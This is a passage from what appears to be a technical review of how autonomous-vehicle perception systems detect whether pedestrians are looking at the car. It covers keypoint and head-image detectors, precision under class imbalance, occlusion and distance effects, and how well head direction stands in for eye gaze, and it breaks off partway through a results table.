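Nearly all of the detector's performance comes from the five head points. But the body points alone still score far above 50, because people who look at a car often also turn their torso towards it. The detector may therefore succeed partly by recognising people who generally face the camera, and it would be harder to tell that someone is looking if she walks along the pavement and turns only her head.

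Adding the picture of the head to the keypoints lowered the score on JAAD to 80.6. Belkada and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the network learned details of particular faces and backgrounds. Their transfer tests support that explanation. When trained on about 10,000 instances from nuScenes instead of on JAAD, the keypoint detector scored 1.3 points lower on JAAD, while the picture-based detector scored 8.6 points lower. Training on LOOK and PIE together raised the keypoint detector's score on JAAD to 87.7, higher than training on JAAD itself.

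The detector scores higher on LOOK than on JAAD, even though it was trained on JAAD. Detectors normally do worse on unfamiliar data, so LOOK must be the easier test. LOOK's campus pictures raise its score, with an AP of 95.1 for head points, but the detector also scores about 90 on the street pictures from KITTI and nuScenes.

All these figures cover only the pedestrians that the pose network found, which on JAAD were 80.1% of those labelled. Suppose the network missed pedestrians who were looking at the same rate as those who weren't. A detector that recognised 80% of the looking pedestrians the network found would then recognise only 64% of all who looked.

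### The fall with box height

Belkada and colleagues expected pictures of the head to work best for people close to the camera and keypoints to work best for those far away. They divided the JAAD test instances into four equal groups by the height of the pedestrian's box and found a different pattern:

| Box height in pixels | Five head points | All 17 points | Head picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 240 | 90.4 | 87.9 | 79.0 |
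| 160 to 240 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 81.2 |
| 110 to 160 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| Under 110 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 75.3 |

Head keypoints outperform the image by 11 points for pedestrians with the tallest bounding boxes, but by only 1 point for those with the smallest. For the smallest boxes, all 17 keypoints work better than the head keypoints alone, presumably because the torso can still be made out when the face cannot. A detector for distant pedestrians therefore depends more on body orientation, and its output is less informative about the head.

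With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall spans 110 pixels at about 15 m. A car at 50 km/h needs roughly 14 m to stop on a dry road, excluding reaction time. The looking label is therefore least reliable for people who are far enough away that the car can still stop in time. A wider lens would shorten the distance at which a person spans 110 pixels.

### Precision when few people look

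At any given moment, most pedestrians on a street are not looking at the car. Belkada and colleagues count 18% of the labelled instances in JAAD as looking, 16% in LOOK and 9% in PIE. Balancing the test sets makes datasets easier to compare, but it also makes the detector's "looking" predictions seem more reliable than they would be in traffic.

If p is the share of people who are looking, r is the recall and f is the share of non-looking people whom the detector wrongly marks as looking, then

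precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose the detector recognises 80% of the people who are looking and wrongly marks 20% of the others. These are invented figures, but a detector with an AP in the high 80s could plausibly produce them at one setting of its threshold. For every 1,000 people:

| Share looking | Correctly marked "looking" | Wrongly marked "looking" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
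| 50%, the balanced test | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 18%, as in JAAD | 144 | 164 | 47% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 9%, as in PIE | 72 | 182 | 28% |

The detector is the same in every row. When one person in ten is looking, more than two thirds of the people it marks as looking are not looking. To return to 80% precision with the same recall, it would have to wrongly mark only about 2% of non-looking people, down from 20%.

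A "not looking" result is more dependable. In the row for 10%, the detector gives that answer for 740 people and is correct for 720 of them, or 97%. But a program that always answered "not looking" would be right 90% of the time. Wrongly detecting a look may lead the car to predict that the pedestrian will wait, whereas missing one only makes the car more cautious than necessary.

### Classifying pictures of the head

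Other researchers classify the image of the head directly. In *Head detection and orientation estimation for pedestrian safety*, Rehder, Kloeden and Stiller (2014) searched only for heads, so their system could find pedestrians whose bodies were largely hidden. Separate classifiers scored a set of fixed directions, and the system refined the result using the torso's orientation and the person's movement. A hidden Markov model, which estimates the current state from each new reading and the likely previous states, then combined the results from successive frames into a continuous angle. They tested the system on video with measured head directions, which are a better reference than an onlooker's impression. The stereo-camera system in *A probabilistic framework for joint pedestrian head and body orientation estimation*, from the same period, had a head orientation error of about 21 degrees,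 which stayed fairly constant up to 25 m.

Results for single pictures depend heavily on how researchers divide the data. *Action and intention recognition of pedestrians in urban traffic* describes a test on JAAD with equal numbers of looking and non-looking heads. When frames from the same clips appeared in both the training and the test data, the best classifier was right 97% of the time. On clips not used in training, the same method reached 70%, and the best alternative 72%. The higher figure may arise because neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so the classifier had trained on near-copies of nearly every test picture. This explanation is simpler than the paper's, which is that the training data were richer. Belkada and colleagues raise the same objection to the original JAAD result for looking. They retrained that method on the official split, which uses different clips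 for training and testing, and got an AP of 75.4.

*Lightweight Pedestrian Head-Orientation Recognition Network for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction* presents a later head classifier, LRHO-CNN. It takes a 50 by 50 pixel picture of a head, passes it through five convolutional layers, which search for small visual patterns, and chooses one of eight directions. It classified 97.35% of the test pictures correctly, and most of its mistakes were between neighbouring directions. VGG-16, a much older and deeper network, scored 97.23%. The difference is about one picture in 800, so the paper's contribution is a smaller network with about the same accuracy.

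The test kept all pictures from one pedestrian track on the same side of the split, so near-identical frames from a track did not appear in both the training and test sets. But the pictures came from four older collections, including surveillance footage from an airport terminal and people on a coffee break. There are only example pictures from JAAD and PIE, seven for each direction, and no error rate. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a head 20 m away is only about 8 pixels wide, and enlarging it to 50 pixels adds no detail.

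Eight directions are too coarse for a looking label. Each covers 45 degrees, so "front" includes heads turned up to 22.5 degrees to either side of the camera. A pedestrian 20 m away could be facing a point 8 m to the side of the car and still count as "front". Even a correct label would be off by about 11 degrees on average if head directions were evenly spread. Wengefeld (2019) makes the same objection to an eight-direction network for pictures of whole people, arguing that its true mean error must be higher than the published 10.6 degrees. He also cites a network with continuous head-angle output, which had a mean error of 20.8 degrees on real-world pictures.

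### Detectors since LOOK

The later *Eye-Contact Transformer*, by Hata, Deguchi and colleagues, uses a sequence of body poses instead of a single set of keypoints, and combines it with features of the surroundings to detect eye contact by distant pedestrians. The sequence can show a head turning when a single frame is unclear. It is less clear that the surroundings help, because a network may learn that people at certain kinds of crossing usually look and then mark a distracted person there as looking.

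In *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding*, Agarwal, Chen and Dariush (2026) used images of faces cropped with hand-drawn boxes. Their dataset, RAID, comes from driving in the San Francisco Bay Area and has looking labels for 695 clips. A network trained on the face images reached an AP of 75.4 for "looking", compared with 46.1 for the same kind of network trained on whole-body images. This suggests that crude cropping explains some of the poor image results in the earlier comparison, where Belkada and colleagues took the upper third of each person's box as the head. It can't explain all of them, because Belkada and colleagues' tighter eye crops did no better. Agarwal and colleagues did not test keypoints, so we still lack a comparison between keypoints and well-cropped face images.

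The face network's AP for "not looking" was higher, at 92.1. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training data having more "not looking" examples. If the test clips have the same imbalance, it accounts for part of the difference, since even guessing gives a higher AP for the more common class.

A car has no hand-drawn face boxes, so Agarwal and colleagues also trained a network to find the faces itself. Its AP was 69.8 for "looking" but only 36.0 for "not looking", probably because a face turned away is harder to find. A system that depends on finding faces would tend to miss people who haven't turned towards the car. A pose network has an advantage here because it can still find the shoulders and hips of someone whose face is hidden.

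### The unclear cases

All three newer datasets leave out people whose head direction was hard to judge. LOOK drops labels that fewer than three of four workers agreed on. RAID has a third label, "Not Sure", for small or obscured faces, and Agarwal and colleagues excluded those faces from training and testing. The reviewers of the LRHO-CNN pictures removed heads that were too unclear to label.

This makes sense because a detector's answer can't be scored when people disagree about the right one. But a car also encounters these unclear pedestrians. Suppose a detector classifies 90% of the clear cases correctly and can only guess at the unclear ones. If one pedestrian in five is unclear, its accuracy over everyone is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%.

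LOOK's agreement rule also removes fewer doubtful cases than it might appear to. If four workers chose between "looking" and "not looking" by coin toss, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time. Workers could also mark a case as ambiguous, which makes the filter stricter. However, annotators using the labelling tool that Belkada and colleagues released only correct initial predictions from a network trained on JAAD and PIE. If the LOOK workers started from such predictions, some of their agreement came from accepting the same suggestion, and the labels may be biased towards an existing detector's predictions.

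A more useful test would keep the unclear faces and check whether the detector scores them near the middle of its range. A car could then treat the pedestrian's gaze as unknown, which is safer than accepting a confident guess about a face that four people could not agree on.

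## What occlusion, distance and viewing angle do to the cues

The looking datasets leave out pedestrians who are unclear, which can happen for several reasons. A parked car may hide a woman's legs. Her face may be under a hood or turned away. A passing van may hide her completely for part of the clip, or she may be in full view but so far away that her head covers only a few pixels. Each of these problems affects the body angle and the looking label differently, and some are easier for a car to recognise than others.

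### What a pose network does with a hidden joint

For each keypoint, a typical pose network scores every position in the image. It outputs the highest-scoring position as the keypoint's location and that score as its confidence. If something covers the joint, every position may score low, and later software can discard the point. The network may instead place the joint where it would normally be, given the rest of the body. Networks learn to do this because the annotators of COCO and similar datasets also marked hidden joints whose positions they could infer. In a group, the highest score may even fall on someone else, so that one pedestrian is assigned a neighbour's shoulder.

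When a keypoint is hidden, the pose network does the least harm by omitting it, because the gap shows in the output. If the network infers the position instead, the result looks like a measurement but tends towards the usual posture. For example, it will probably place a hidden nose in line with the chest, which erases the head turn that the car needs to detect. If it uses another pedestrian's shoulder, the estimated torso can turn by almost any angle, and the confidence may be high because that shoulder is clearly visible.

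Fan (2026), in *Uncovering the Blind Spots of OKS-mAP*, scored four pose networks separately on visible and hidden keypoints. The best, ViTPose-L, had an average precision of 0.80 on COCO overall but only 0.33 on hidden keypoints. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the hidden-keypoint score counts every person in the dataset, and only 56% have a hidden keypoint, so even a perfect network would score about 0.56. On the CrowdPose dataset, the same method gives visible keypoints a lower score than hidden ones, 0.50 against 0.63.

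Fan's joint angles are better evidence. On COCO, ViTPose-L's root-mean-square error for the elbow angle was 14.9 degrees when the elbow was visible and 28.0 degrees when it was hidden. For the knee, the error rose from 12.6 to 28.5 degrees. These are limb angles, so the errors don't translate directly into an error in body orientation.

Occlusion should affect estimates of the torso less than those of the head. *Benchmarking 3D Human Pose Estimation Models under Occlusions* (2025) hid one keypoint at a time and found larger errors for the nose, head, wrists and feet than for the shoulders, hips, knees and elbows. *SAFER-Activities* (2026) also found the head among the hardest parts to locate, along with the knees and ankles, in laboratory recordings of wheelchair users. The paper suggests that these points are often partly hidden when the person isn't facing the camera.

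### Legs behind a parked car

A car may fail to detect a pedestrian at all when their legs are hidden. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from street scenes in 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was higher when a joint was hidden than when it was visible, by an average of 21.1 percentage points for joints in the lower body, 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

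The detectors missed 22.5% of all pedestrians at that threshold. On average, 39% of joints in the dataset were hidden. If the same share of lower-body joints was hidden, the detectors missed roughly 14% of people when a given lower-body joint was visible and 35% when it was hidden. These differences can't be attributed to any single joint, because a car that hides someone's ankles usually hides their knees too.

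The effect of hidden joints depends on the detector. For lower-body joints, it was about 6 points with Cascade R-CNN, the most reliable of the eight detectors. For ankles and knees, it was about 33 points with YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector. Further training on pedestrian images reduced the effect of hidden ankles on a smaller YOLO model from 33 to 21 points.

The 4.7-point rise in miss rate for the head probably understates the effect of covering the face. Khoshkdahan and colleagues count a joint as hidden even when the person's own body hides it, so the hidden-face group includes everyone seen from behind. The detectors found those people more easily than others, which lowers the group's miss rate. An umbrella in front of a face could therefore raise the miss rate by more than 4.7 points.

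If the detector does find the woman behind the parked car, the geometric formula can still recover her body angle. A guessed hip position has little effect as long as the shoulder positions are right. The formula uses the shoulders and the middle of the hips, but when the shoulders are level, the hips don't affect the horizontal direction. In the earlier example, where the torso was turned 30 degrees, moving the mid-hip 20 cm towards the camera changes the result from (−0.1, 0, 0.173) to (−0.1, 0.069, 0.173). Only the second number changes, and it describes an upward tilt, so the horizontal direction is still 30 degrees.

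Networks that learn the angle from the picture can be less accurate when a person is partly hidden, because a partial view may not resemble their training pictures. Zhao and colleagues tested the MEBOW network on partly visible people, and its mean error rose from 8.4 to 16.3 degrees on MEBOW's own pictures. On Human3.6M, a set of laboratory recordings, it rose from 10.0 to 43.8 degrees, and the share of estimates within 30 degrees of the truth fell from 98% to 56%. Monoloco++, which uses only joint positions, was less affected on MEBOW's pictures, where its error rose from 12.5 to 14.6 degrees.

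These figures are probably too pessimistic for a pedestrian behind a parked car. Zhao and colleagues were mainly concerned with a robot that follows a person closely and sees only the legs, which look much the same from the front and the back. A parked car hides the legs but leaves the shoulders and face in view.

The looking label should also remain correct, since the face is visible, but the rescaling step of Belkada and colleagues can interfere. In the earlier example, the woman's nose had a vertical coordinate of −0.43. If a parked car hides her legs and the pose network omits them, her box might shrink from 150 to 75 pixels, which would change the nose coordinate to −0.87. If the car also hides her hips, every coordinate depends on a guessed hip position, because the detector measures from the hips. The detector can learn to handle this only if its training data include enough people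 behind cars.

### People seen from the side

A pedestrian's own body can also hide her joints, as when the near shoulder covers the far one in profile. *PoseExaminer* (2023) searched for poses on which a 3D pose network fails. The average error in those failures rose from 151 mm with no body rotation to 176 mm at a half-turn, the largest rotation. Ordinary errors would be smaller, since the search selected for bad cases.

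Detection also depends on orientation. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed people seen from the side 3.0 percentage points more often than people seen from the front, and 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. The detectors also missed people with straight legs close together, who are usually standing, 6.8 points more often than people with bent or spread legs.

Both findings apply to the woman waiting at the kerb. When the car is 30 m away, she is standing still with her torso turned 84 degrees from the camera, which counts as a side view. At 5 m the angle is 59 degrees, which barely counts as a front view. So she is in the harder group while the car still has room to stop. The two differences may not be additive, since Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured them separately.

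### A missing face is not always a face turned away

When a pose network finds no nose or eyes, the pedestrian may be facing away, or the camera may have failed to capture her face. A program that records both cases as "not looking" mistakes a sensor failure for information about the pedestrian's behavior.

The other keypoints can help to tell the two apart:

| Situation | Likely keypoints | Conclusion about the head |
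|---|---|---|
| Rear view | No nose or eyes; left shoulder on the left of the picture | Facing away, so not looking |
| Hood, seen from the front | Ears missing, perhaps also nose and eyes; left shoulder on the right | Not observed |
| Umbrella held low | No head points; clear hips and legs | Not observed |
| Night | Low confidence for most of the body | Not observed, and body angle doubtful |

A missing face justifies the answer "not looking" only when the pedestrian is seen from behind. When a hood or umbrella hides the face, the torso may still face the car, so the pedestrian could well be looking at it. At night, a missing face is better evidence of poor lighting than of where the pedestrian is looking.

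The shoulder check can fail when the face is covered, because a pose network may use the face to tell the left shoulder from the right and can swap them without it. The check would then classify a hooded man facing the car as facing away, and no low confidence score would flag the error to downstream software. The check is more reliable when the feet or the previous half-second of video indicate the same orientation.

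How much a missing face reveals also depends on how often the camera fails. Suppose 30% of pedestrians face away, and the network never finds a nose or eyes on them. Suppose it also misses the faces of 5% of the others by day and 50% at night. The chance that someone with a missing face is really facing away is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 90% by day

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 46% at night

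The numbers are invented, but they show why a rule that works by day can fail in the dark. PIE was filmed in daylight, so a crossing model trained on it would have little chance to learn the difference.

Whether a "not looking" label makes a car more cautious depends on how the car uses it. If the car uses the label to judge awareness, it should take more care around someone who hasn't seen it. A crossing predictor may instead treat the label as a sign that the person is less likely to cross. In the JAAD count, 71% of the people who looked went on to cross, compared with 40% of those who didn't, and a model that learns this pattern will lower its estimate of a crossing when it receives "not looking". An umbrella would then make the pedestrian seem less likely to step out, although her behaviour hadn't changed.

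A detector that classifies pedestrians as looking or not looking also needs a "not observed" output. A score near 0.5 can't indicate this, because it could come from a clearly visible face turned halfway or from a face the camera barely captured.

### When the whole person disappears

A passing van or another pedestrian can hide a person completely for part of a clip, leaving no record of their body orientation, head gaze or position in those frames. In *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to fill such gaps before predicting whether the person will cross.

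Their model receives 15 video frames, about half a second, with the pedestrian's box and the car's speed in each. During training, the system adds random noise to complete sequences and a network learns to estimate that noise. In use, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in 100 steps. At each step it combines two sources:

X = M ⊙ X_network + (1 − M) ⊙ X_observed

M is 1 for hidden frames and 0 for visible ones, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The network's estimate fills the hidden frames, while the visible ones are based on the real observations. A second network then predicts crossing from the completed sequence.

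Liu and colleagues created the gaps artificially by deleting one to five frames, either scattered through the clip or consecutive. The table gives accuracy, followed by AUROC:

| Hidden frames | PIE, scattered | PIE, consecutive | JAAD, scattered | JAAD, consecutive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.87 / 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.93 |
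| 5 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.93 |

The scores barely fall as more frames are missing, and filling the gaps seems to be the reason. Without that step, accuracy on PIE with five scattered frames missing was 0.83 and AUROC was 0.82.

Older models lost more accuracy. PCPA uses bounding boxes, images, body pose and speed, and its accuracy on PIE fell from 0.83 to 0.70 as the number of scattered gaps rose from one to five. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model with more kinds of input loses more information in each hidden frame. But SFRNN uses the same four inputs and its accuracy fell only from 0.82 to 0.77, so the model's design must matter too.

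The gaps in this test are short. Five frames last a sixth of a second, and a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 23 cm in that time. Someone walking behind a parked van 5 m long would be out of sight for more than three seconds, far longer than the whole clip. The test also deletes the data on the car's own speed, which a real car would still have.

The model restores bounding boxes and vehicle speed, but not posture. Its restored boxes are off by about 15 pixels on average, which is accurate enough to continue a pedestrian's path. But at 20 m, with the camera used in the earlier examples, her shoulders are only 20 pixels apart, so a restored box gives almost no indication of which way she faces. The model also can't recover a head turn she made while hidden.

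Bounding boxes can also cause errors even when the pedestrian is fully visible. Liu and colleagues describe a pedestrian who stood still near a corner while the car's motion made the box grow and drift, and the model wrongly predicted a crossing. Keypoints showing both feet planted might have corrected this, but the study didn't test it.

### When the person is too small

Unlike the other problems, distance can make the cues unreliable even when every joint is in plain view. The pose network may find all the joints but place them too inaccurately to be useful. For instance, the typical head-angle error grows from 20 degrees at 20 m to about 28 degrees at 28 m. Body-angle estimates also get worse with distance, but less so because the torso is larger than the head.

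Most pedestrians in PIE appear small in the images. Liu and colleagues put the typical box height at 60 to 120 pixels, which corresponds to about 14 to 28 m for a 1.7 m person and a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Their model was most accurate on boxes more than 500 pixels high, but at that size the person would be about 3 m away, and a prediction would come too late to be of much use.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hidden joints and side views still raised the miss rate for closer pedestrians, when they repeated their tests on people more than 110 pixels tall in the image.

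A car can at least detect this failure easily from the height of the pedestrian's bounding box. It could withhold the looking label below some height, regardless of the network's confidence score.

A longer lens would also help, since tripling the focal length to 3,000 pixels would cut the head error at 20 m from about 20 degrees to 7. But the field of view of an image 1,920 pixels wide would shrink from 88 to 36 degrees, and a pedestrian standing 3 m to the side would leave the image when the car was still 9 m away. The car would need a second, wider-angle camera to keep her in view.

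### Using only the head

If parked cars mostly hide legs, a predictor could rely on the head instead of the body. *FHPE-Net* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does this by replacing body keypoints with three head angles: yaw (turning left or right), pitch (nodding) and roll (tilting sideways). The model also uses the pedestrian's bounding box, the car's speed and a map of which parts of the image show road, buildings, vehicles and people.

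FHPE-Net reached an accuracy of 0.90 on PIE, compared with 0.87 for PCPA. Removing the head angles lowered its accuracy to 0.82. Yang and colleagues also tested 427 clips in which something hid between a quarter and three quarters of the pedestrian. FHPE-Net outperformed the older models on these clips and lost less accuracy. The degree of occlusion in such tests is approximate because an annotator usually estimates it. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (2022) proposes calculating it from keypoints and the person's outline instead.

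When Yang and colleagues added body keypoints to the model, accuracy fell to 0.87. They blame the difficulty of finding joints on distant or partly hidden people. But adding a picture of the pedestrian's immediate surroundings, which contains no keypoints, also lowered accuracy to 0.87. The model may have performed worse because of the extra inputs themselves.

FHPE-Net also discards the sign of the head angles, so a head turned 60 degrees to the left gets the same value as one turned 60 degrees to the right. The model can learn how far the face is turned from the camera, but not whether it is turned towards the road or away from it.

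Relying on the head alone helps when parked cars hide part of the body, but it leaves the predictor with no posture cue when a hood, an umbrella or long distance obscures the head. Yang and colleagues saw this in their own failure cases, where poor light and distance made the head-angle estimates unreliable for pedestrians on an overcast day. A predictor that used the head when it was clearly visible and the torso otherwise would cover more cases.

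### Tracking, lidar and more cameras

Tracking a person over time can fill short gaps in observation and help explain why a face is missing. If a woman was facing the car a fifth of a second ago and her face disappears while her shoulders stay still, something has probably covered it. But past angles soon go out of date: a glance lasts a second or less, so a look observed two seconds ago is weak evidence of where the person is looking now. The torso of someone waiting at the kerb probably changes direction less often.

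Fan found that smoothing each keypoint's path over time with a filter reduced the share of sudden jumps by 9 to 10% for two pose networks, with practically no loss of accuracy. But the test included only people the network had detected in at least ten consecutive frames, and these stretches covered about 53% of the labelled frames. The result therefore doesn't show that smoothing can recover people the network loses.

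Lidar supplies its own light, so it should help at night. It would help mainly with body angle, because it locates the nose poorly. Parked cars still block it. Yang and colleagues propose adding lidar or radar for darkness and bad weather, but they didn't test either.

Extra cameras on the same car add little. Two cameras 1.5 m apart see a pedestrian 20 m away from directions that differ by only 4 degrees, so a hood that hides the face from one will usually hide it from the other. A camera at the intersection, such as the one in Kim and colleagues' warning system, could see the pedestrian from a very different angle, but the car would then depend on equipment that most streets don't have.

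### Training on hidden people and passing on the doubt

Some of the loss comes from training data that show too few hidden people. In 2018, Sárándi, Linder and colleagues found that a leading pose method was sensitive to even small amounts of occlusion (*How Robust is 3D Human Pose Estimation to Occlusion?*). Pasting artificial obstacles into the training pictures made it more robust and also improved its results on fully visible people. Fan similarly found that extra training on scenes of heavily overlapping people cut the error for hidden elbows on the OCHuman dataset from 57.7 to 45.7 degrees. Zhao and colleagues' own network, which draws on more pose data and also learns six foot keypoints, cut the error on partial views of Human3.6M from 43.8 to 21.7 degrees.

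Even the reduced errors are large, so the car also needs a way to detect unreliable angle estimates. In *Hybrid Augmented Model for Detecting Pedestrian Attention*, Wang, Zhdanov and Zhdanov (2026) warn against systems that fail silently when the eyes are blurred or covered. Their program uses eye direction when the estimate is reliable enough. Otherwise it calculates head direction from points on the face, and if it can't find those, a small network estimates head direction from the image of the face.

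On 101 street photographs, this raised the share of valid outputs from 95% to 99%. That figure measures how often the program gave a usable answer, not how often the answer was right. The last step also produces a direction from a very poor picture, which can hide a failure the system should report. Because the program starts by finding faces, it cannot give a direction for a pedestrian seen from behind or one whose face is behind an umbrella.

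Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that observations marked as missing harm accuracy less than inaccurate ones. With five frames hidden, their model had an accuracy of 0.90. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5, presumably in pixels, to the remaining observations reduced accuracy to 0.83, and a standard deviation of 10 reduced it to 0.71. Hiding more frames had barely reduced accuracy, because the mask identified the missing values for the model.

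The same approach could work for posture. For each cue, the perception system would give the crossing predictor the estimated angle, its confidence in that estimate, whether the camera can see the body part, and how long ago it last did. The predictor would have to train on clips in which some body parts are missing. Otherwise, if a missing nose is recorded at position zero, the predictor might treat it as a real nose in the corner of the image. Confidence scores would still not reveal when a joint assigned to one pedestrian belongs to another nearby.

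## How far head direction stands in for eye gaze

Even when nothing hides a pedestrian's face, a car's camera can rarely make out where her eyes point. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a head 0.15 m wide spans 7.5 pixels at 20 m, and an eyeball spans about one. If she turns only her eyes by 30 degrees, her pupils move about 6 mm sideways, or 0.3 pixels. If she turns her head by 30 degrees, the tip of her nose moves 5.5 cm relative to her ears, or about 2.8 pixels.

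Vehicles therefore measure the head and rely on premise 3, that head direction shows where the eyes look. Researchers who study conversations also use head direction in place of gaze. *Tracking Gaze and Visual Focus of Attention of People* (2017) explains that no gaze estimator of the time worked for people who weren't facing the camera or whose eyes were partly hidden.

### Attempts to read the eyes from street video

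In *Research on pupil tracking techniques for autonomous driving systems*, Wang, Zhdanov and Zhdanov (2025) of ITMO University in St Petersburg tried to detect pedestrians' gaze directly from their eyes. They aimed for a range of 30 m because a car at 60 km/h needs 20 to 30 m to brake. Their program finds 468 points on the face and four on each iris. It distinguishes left from right by measuring how far the iris lies from the midpoint between the corners of the eye. For up and down, it uses a neural network that estimates gaze from enlarged images of the eyes.

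The network's mean error was 13 to 14 degrees on MPIIGaze, a standard collection of close-up faces. The same study criticises full-body pose methods for gaze errors of up to 15 degrees, so by its own figures, using the eyes helped little. It also reports an error of 0.05 degrees under ideal conditions, but that figure probably measures how steady the estimates are rather than how accurate. The program averages a person's gaze over several frames, defines the result as straight ahead, and then logs how far later estimates stray from it. A car can't do this calibration with a pedestrian, who would have to look into its camera first.

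The method fails at distances far shorter than 30 m. At 3 m from an ordinary 1080p computer camera, the eye region measured 22 by 1 pixels, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they are far from their goal.

Wang and colleagues' 2026 program falls back on head direction when it can't read the eyes. They used a long lens and street scenes at 15 m or more. The program classified about three quarters of the faces as nearly frontal and gave them a neutral label instead of a direction. The eyes matter most for these faces, because someone whose head points roughly at the car may be looking at it or at something beside it. The study reports no angular error, so it doesn't show how accurate the eye estimates were at that range.

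A much longer lens would narrow the view too far. A camera would need a focal length of 10,000 pixels for an eye opening about 3 cm wide to span 10 pixels at 30 m. It would then cover only 11 degrees, so it would have to swivel to follow each person.

### How the eyes, head and torso share a look

The more of a gaze shift people make with their eyes, the more a car misses by measuring only the head. The eyes can turn about 55 degrees to either side, but people tend to keep them within a more comfortable 25 degrees, as Franchak, McGee and Blanch (2021) explain in *Adapting the coordination of eyes and head to differences in task*. In laboratory tests, people make shifts of less than 20 to 30 degrees with the eyes alone, and the head contributes more as the shift grows. People also move their trunk and legs for very large turns, such as those of up to 180 degrees that Anastasopoulos, Naushahi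 and colleagues (2015) studied in *Fast gaze reorientations by combined movements*.

People turn their heads to shift their gaze more while walking than the laboratory results suggest. Franchak and colleagues fitted 28 students with an eye tracker and a motion sensor on the head, and had them walk along a campus path and search a courtyard for hidden targets. The head contributed even to gaze shifts of 10 to 20 degrees. Eyes and head contributed roughly equally to shifts of up to about 50 degrees, and the head contributed more than the eyes to larger ones. The head's share was larger during the search than during the walk, whatever the size of the shift. Checking a street for traffic is probably closer to searching, so a pedestrian's head may reveal more about gaze at the kerb than along the pavement.

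These are averages. The review *Vision toolkit part 1* describes "head movers", who turn their heads with nearly every shift of gaze, and "non-head movers", who don't. The two groups differ in shifts below about 40 degrees, but larger shifts require everyone to turn their head. A non-head mover could therefore check a car 30 degrees to one side without a head turn that the camera could detect.

### Looks that a camera misses or invents

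The woman at the kerb has her torso facing straight across the road, so a car 30 m away is 84 degrees to the side of where her torso points. If she looks at the car by turning her eyes a comfortable 25 degrees and her head the other 59, her head points 25 degrees short of the car. An eight-direction classifier would miss this look, because it counts a head as "front" only within 22.5 degrees. People who face across the road are the most likely to produce such misses, and they are also the people it matters most for a car to classify correctly.

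The opposite error affects people who walk along the pavement towards the traffic. When a car is 30 m ahead of a man walking 3 m to the side of its path, it is only 6 degrees away from his straight-ahead direction. His head points almost at the camera whenever he faces forward, so a detector may mark him as looking at the car when he is watching someone walking in front of him.

*Tracking Gaze and Visual Focus of Attention of People* describes one remedy, which is to treat head direction as the centre of a cone and accept any target inside it. Eye and head direction can differ by 35 degrees, and a cone wide enough to allow for this extends 14 m to each side at a distance of 20 m. It would catch the woman's look but also include the man and many others who are looking elsewhere. A narrower cone would exclude more of these people but miss more real looks.

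A car could also use the torso to correct the estimate. If the head makes half of each turn, then

gaze angle = 2 × head angle − torso angle

so a head turned 30 degrees from the torso implies a gaze 60 degrees from it. But the formula doubles any error in the head angle. With independent errors of 20 degrees for the head and 15 for the torso, both realistic at 20 m, the result has a typical error of √(40² + 15²), or 43 degrees. At that distance the correction adds more error than it removes.

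Head direction is better at ruling out a look at the car than at confirming one. Someone whose head points more than about 55 degrees away from the car can't turn their eyes far enough to look at it. To allow for twice the typical measurement error of 20 degrees, the car would have to measure a head angle of about 95 degrees to be nearly certain that the person isn't looking. So at 20 m, a single frame can rule out a look only when the head is in profile or turned further away.

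### A virtual street with eye tracking

Li, Feng and Krueger (2026), in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, tested how much worse a predictor performs when it uses head direction instead of eye gaze. Fifty-one people, mostly students, wore a virtual-reality headset and walked through a simulated shopping street while automated shuttles approached at 15 km/h. The street had no crossings, lane markings or traffic lights. The headset recorded head and eye direction 20 times a second, and the analysis used 537 trials.

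The researchers varied the angle between the pedestrian's and the shuttle's directions of travel. The shuttle came from behind the pedestrian's shoulder at 45 degrees, from the side at 90 degrees, and from ahead and to one side at 135 degrees. They also varied whether the shuttle yielded, whether it displayed a red or green pedestrian symbol, and whether a second shuttle followed 3 or 5 seconds later.

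The angle affected how closely people's head direction matched their eye gaze. At 45 degrees, some people turned their heads fully towards the shuttle, while others showed a large difference between head and gaze direction. At 135 degrees, the head and eyes pointed in nearly the same direction.

Li and colleagues then trained a network to predict each person's path over the next two seconds from the previous two. The baseline version received the person's movement and distance from the shuttles. Other versions also received the direction of the head or of the eyes. The score is the *final displacement error*, the distance between the predicted and actual positions at the end of the two seconds. It was 23.90 cm for the baseline, and the other results depended on how the researchers expressed the angle:

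| Angle given as | Error with head | Error with eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees from a fixed direction | 23.78 cm | 23.32 cm |
| Degrees from the walking direction | 23.19 cm | 23.28 cm |
| Cosine and sine of the fixed-direction angle | 23.69 cm | 22.95 cm |

Eye gaze was more accurate than head direction in two rows of the table, and head direction was slightly more accurate in the other. However, the paper elsewhere gives 24.43 cm for eye gaze in the first row, which would be worse than the baseline. The best eye-gaze version was only 0.24 cm more accurate than the best head-direction version. After accounting for multiple comparisons, Li and colleagues describe this difference as directional, not conclusive.

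The results for the best head and eye versions show where the difference arises:

| Approach angle | Baseline | With head | With eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 27.23 cm | 26.39 cm | 25.77 cm |
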